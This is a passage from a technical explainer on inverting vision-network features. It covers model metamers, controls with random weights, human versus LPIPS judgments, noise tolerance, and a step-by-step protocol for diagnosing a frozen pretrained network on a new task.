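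These results can be consistent with the samples from SimCLR's backbone, which kept an animal's pose, size and background, because the two methods search different sets of images. A diffusion generator produces only natural-looking images, and among those the features may determine nearly everything visible. A search over all possible images also finds patterns that look like noise but match the same features. A good reconstruction from a sampler or decoder is therefore evidence that the features distinguish one photograph from another, but not that they distinguish photographs from other kinds of images.

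For a new task on ordinary photographs, the network's ability to tell them apart matters most. The metamers matter more when the network may receive unusual or deliberately altered images.

#### What makes metamers recognisable

Adversarial training made metamers from the late layers much more recognisable, though still less so than photographs. Adding random noise of the same size during training didn't have this effect. Feather and colleagues also added a smoothness penalty like Mahendran and Vedaldi's to the search for metamers of an ordinary AlexNet. This helped people recognise the metamers, but not as much as adversarial training did.

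Like people, other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of many vision networks, the metamers that people found hard to recognise were generally also hard for other networks. Much of what an ordinary network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than a consequence of the task.

Passing the test would not prove much about a network. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that simply copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers.

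### Failed searches

A poor reconstruction may be the fault of the search. The blank images that Onoo and colleagues got from CLIP are one example.

Feather and colleagues required every metamer to meet two conditions. Its features had to match the original image's more closely, by three different measures, than the features of any of a million random pairs of training images matched each other. The network, or a linear classifier trained on top of it, also had to give the metamer and the original the same label. The first condition is a low standard, but the correlations they obtained were generally close to 1.

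Feather and colleagues also had to change the search to get good matches. Many networks use a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. Its slope is zero for negative inputs, so the search gets no information about how to activate a feature that is off. They fixed this by treating the slope as 1 at the layer they were matching. Without this change, a researcher might conclude that the features had lost information when the search had stalled.

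Penalties can worsen the feature match. With the heaviest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first ReLU layer met the conditions. Studies should therefore report the remaining mismatch alongside their pictures, as a fraction of the typical mismatch between two unrelated photographs.

### Untrained networks

A good reconstruction doesn't show that training taught the network to keep anything, because random weights can preserve an image too. Take two features with arbitrary weights:

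$$h_1 = 3a - b, \qquad h_2 = a + 2b$$

For the two-pixel image $(a,b) = (8,2)$, the features $h_1 = 3a - b$ and $h_2 = a + 2b$ equal 22 and 12. The original pixels follow exactly from $a = (2h_1 + h_2)/7$ and $b = (3h_2 - h_1)/7$. Almost any other choice of weights would also allow exact recovery, as long as there are at least as many features as pixels.

Onoo and colleagues give an example that involves no training. They simulated 100 neurons that each respond most strongly to one position along a line. They added noise to the responses and looked for the position whose noise-free responses were closest to the noisy ones. A wide range of noisy responses still led back to the original position, because using 100 numbers to describe one is highly redundant.

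The control is to invert the same layer of the same architecture with random weights, using the same method and number of steps. If the random network's reconstructions are just as good, the architecture is enough to explain them. If the random network keeps the position of objects and the trained one doesn't, training has probably removed that information. If the method uses a learned decoder, the researcher has to train a new one on the random network's features, because a decoder trained on the other network's features would fail on them.

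Searching for an image that matches the features may be easier or harder with an untrained network than with a trained one, which complicates this control. Comparing the feature mismatches that remain after the search helps here too.

### The choice of judge

The network that scores the reconstructions can also affect the result, which may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues and Ericsson and colleagues ranked supervised and contrastive ResNets differently. Nanda and colleagues compared LPIPS with human judgments by asking Amazon Mechanical Turk workers whether each image looked more like the target photograph or the starting noise. The table gives the percentage of images judged closer to the target, with the spread over four versions of LPIPS.

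| Network | People | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, robust | 99.5 | 53.6 ± 20.6 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet, robust | 95.5 | 59.4 ± 21.5 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, robust | 93.2 | 53.4 ± 20.2 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ordinary | 5.3 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust | 96.0 | 87.3 ± 9.5 |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10, robust | 38.8 | 4.0 ± 3.9 |

LPIPS separates robust networks from ordinary ones, but it is a poor tool for ranking the robust networks because the differences between them are small compared with the spread. On ImageNet, it ranks the robust VGG16 above the robust ResNet-50, while people do the opposite, and it greatly underestimates how similar the images look to people. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LPIPS is a reliable substitute for people because it ranks networks similarly.

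The survey question was also easy, since a blurry photograph looks more like a photograph than like noise. In a harder version, people had to match each reconstruction to one of three similar photographs. They still got 97.1% right for the robust ResNet-50.

The best precaution is to use several measures, such as a plain pixel measure, LPIPS with more than one backbone network, and an encoder trained differently from the networks under comparison. If the measures give different rankings, the study should report the disagreement instead of choosing one ranking. A small survey can settle the important cases.

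### Recovery from heavily perturbed features

Many images can have nearly the same features, as model metamers show. *Readout Representation* examines the opposite case, in which the same image can be recovered from many different features. Onoo and colleagues define an image's representation as the set of all features from which a chosen method can recover that image.

Photographs could be recovered almost perfectly from features in the lower and middle convolutional layers of VGG19, even after added noise had moved those features to a correlation distance of up to 0.8 from the originals. At a distance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the features. Lower and middle layers of DINOv2 gave similar results, but in CLIP only the lower layers did.

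Redundancy helps explain this tolerance of noise. VGG19's first layer produces 64 numbers for each pixel, while the image itself has three, so the layer has about 21 times as many numbers as the image. If the layer stored 21 noisy copies of every pixel, averaging them would reduce the variance of the noise from ten times the signal's variance to about half of it. Photographs are also smooth, which helps remove more of the noise. Across several networks, layers with more features tended to tolerate more noise, although the pattern was weaker in the deeper layers.

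How much a failed match matters depends on the layer. In VGG19's early layers, features can be far from the target and still lead to the right picture, so a moderate mismatch does little harm. In the deepest layers, the same mismatch could mean a quite different picture.

Onoo and colleagues suggest that tolerance to noise could also help diagnose how a network performs on individual images. Photographs that VGG19 classified correctly had higher tolerance than misclassified ones, especially in later layers, but the comparison included only eight of each. Images of pure random noise had a tolerance of zero in every layer. The deep image prior used as the generator may be partly responsible, since it is slow to reproduce noise. Repeating the test by pixel descent would separate the generator's effect from the network's.

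Recovering an image from perturbed features also doesn't show that later layers would still work with those features. The search runs only the layers up to the one being inverted, so later layers never process the perturbed features.

### Recoverable information can be useless

Even a very accurate reconstruction may be only weak evidence that the features suit a new task. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that the parts of an image that most affect pixel error are the least useful for recognising objects.

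One experiment used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. The leading patterns explain most of the variation in pixel values and are mainly broad areas of light, dark and colour. The later patterns contain the fine detail. Only some of these patterns were kept in every image of TinyImagenet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and a classifier was then trained and tested on the resulting images.

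| Patterns kept | Share of pixel variance | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading patterns | 90% | 45% |
| Last patterns | 20% | 55% |

The two sets overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. An image rebuilt from the leading patterns has a much lower pixel error, but a classifier learns less from it. Pixel error therefore penalizes a slightly wrong sky much more than a missing outline.

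How much reconstruction and classification conflict depends on the images. The two tasks needed much the same patterns for datasets without backgrounds, but backgrounds, more classes and higher resolution made them less alike.

#### Two autoencoders with the same error

In a second experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of ResNet-34 autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes. One autoencoder in each pair learned only to reconstruct images, and the other also learned to classify them from the same features. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%.

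The reconstructions alone give no reason to prefer either network. A linear probe could have missed information stored in a form it couldn't read, but the difference between the networks was also large with non-linear probes. The small remaining pixel errors may affect different details in the two networks' reconstructions, and perhaps only one network loses the details that separate the classes.

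An autoencoder also learns the leading patterns first. Its reconstructions can therefore look good long before its features become useful for recognition, and further training can improve the features with little visible change in the reconstructions.

Masked autoencoders such as MAE partly avoid the problem by hiding patches of the image. Balestriero and LeCun analysed simplified linear networks and found that hiding patches can align reconstruction better with classification, depending on the dataset and the size of the patches. In the same analysis, adding Gaussian noise has no effect on classification. For real networks, they cite results in which MAE's ImageNet accuracy was about 50% without masking and 74% with it.

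These experiments are about networks trained to reconstruct images, while feature inversion is usually applied to networks trained for something else. In both cases, a lower pixel error doesn't make one pretrained network a better choice than another unless the new task depends on the details that lowered it.

### A protocol for debugging a transferred network

Suppose that a frozen pretrained network does badly at sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and its owner suspects that the features have lost colour. Inversion can help to find the cause if it comes with a probe and an intervention:

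1. Choose the layer that the new classifier reads. Invert photographs from the new task, including some that the classifier gets right and some that it gets wrong.
2. Use at least two methods that add detail in different ways, such as the deep image prior and a trained decoder. Record the remaining feature mismatch for each.
3. Repeat the inversions on the same architecture with random weights.
4. Recolour some of the photographs and invert them again. If the reconstructions follow the change, the features contain colour in a form that the method can recover.
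5. Train a linear probe and a small neural network to read the colour from the features. Test both on photographs that neither has seen. If they fail, try earlier layers.
6. Remove the colour information from the features and measure the new classifier's accuracy. One way is to find the directions in which features change when a photograph turns grey, then set the features to their average value along those directions.

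The intervention needs two controls. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much accuracy falls just because the features have become unusual. Retraining the probes on the edited features shows whether the colour information is gone, since removing a few directions may leave it in a non-linear form.

The combined results point to different repairs.

| Result | Likely problem | What to try |
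|---|---|---|
| Neither probe can read colour at any layer | Pretraining removed it, or stored it in a form that is hard to read | A network pretrained with weaker colour augmentation |
| The probes succeed only at earlier layers | The later layers dropped it | Features from an earlier layer, or fine-tuning |
| Only the small neural network succeeds | A linear classifier can't read it | A larger classifier, or fine-tuning |
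| Both probes succeed, but removing colour doesn't lower accuracy | The new classifier isn't using it | More varied training photographs for the new task |
| Both probes succeed, and removing colour lowers accuracy | The classifier already uses colour, so something else is wrong | The same tests for another property, such as texture or position |

If the owner fine-tunes the network, steps 1 to 6 apply again to the fine-tuned version, because its features may no longer resemble those used to make the first pictures.
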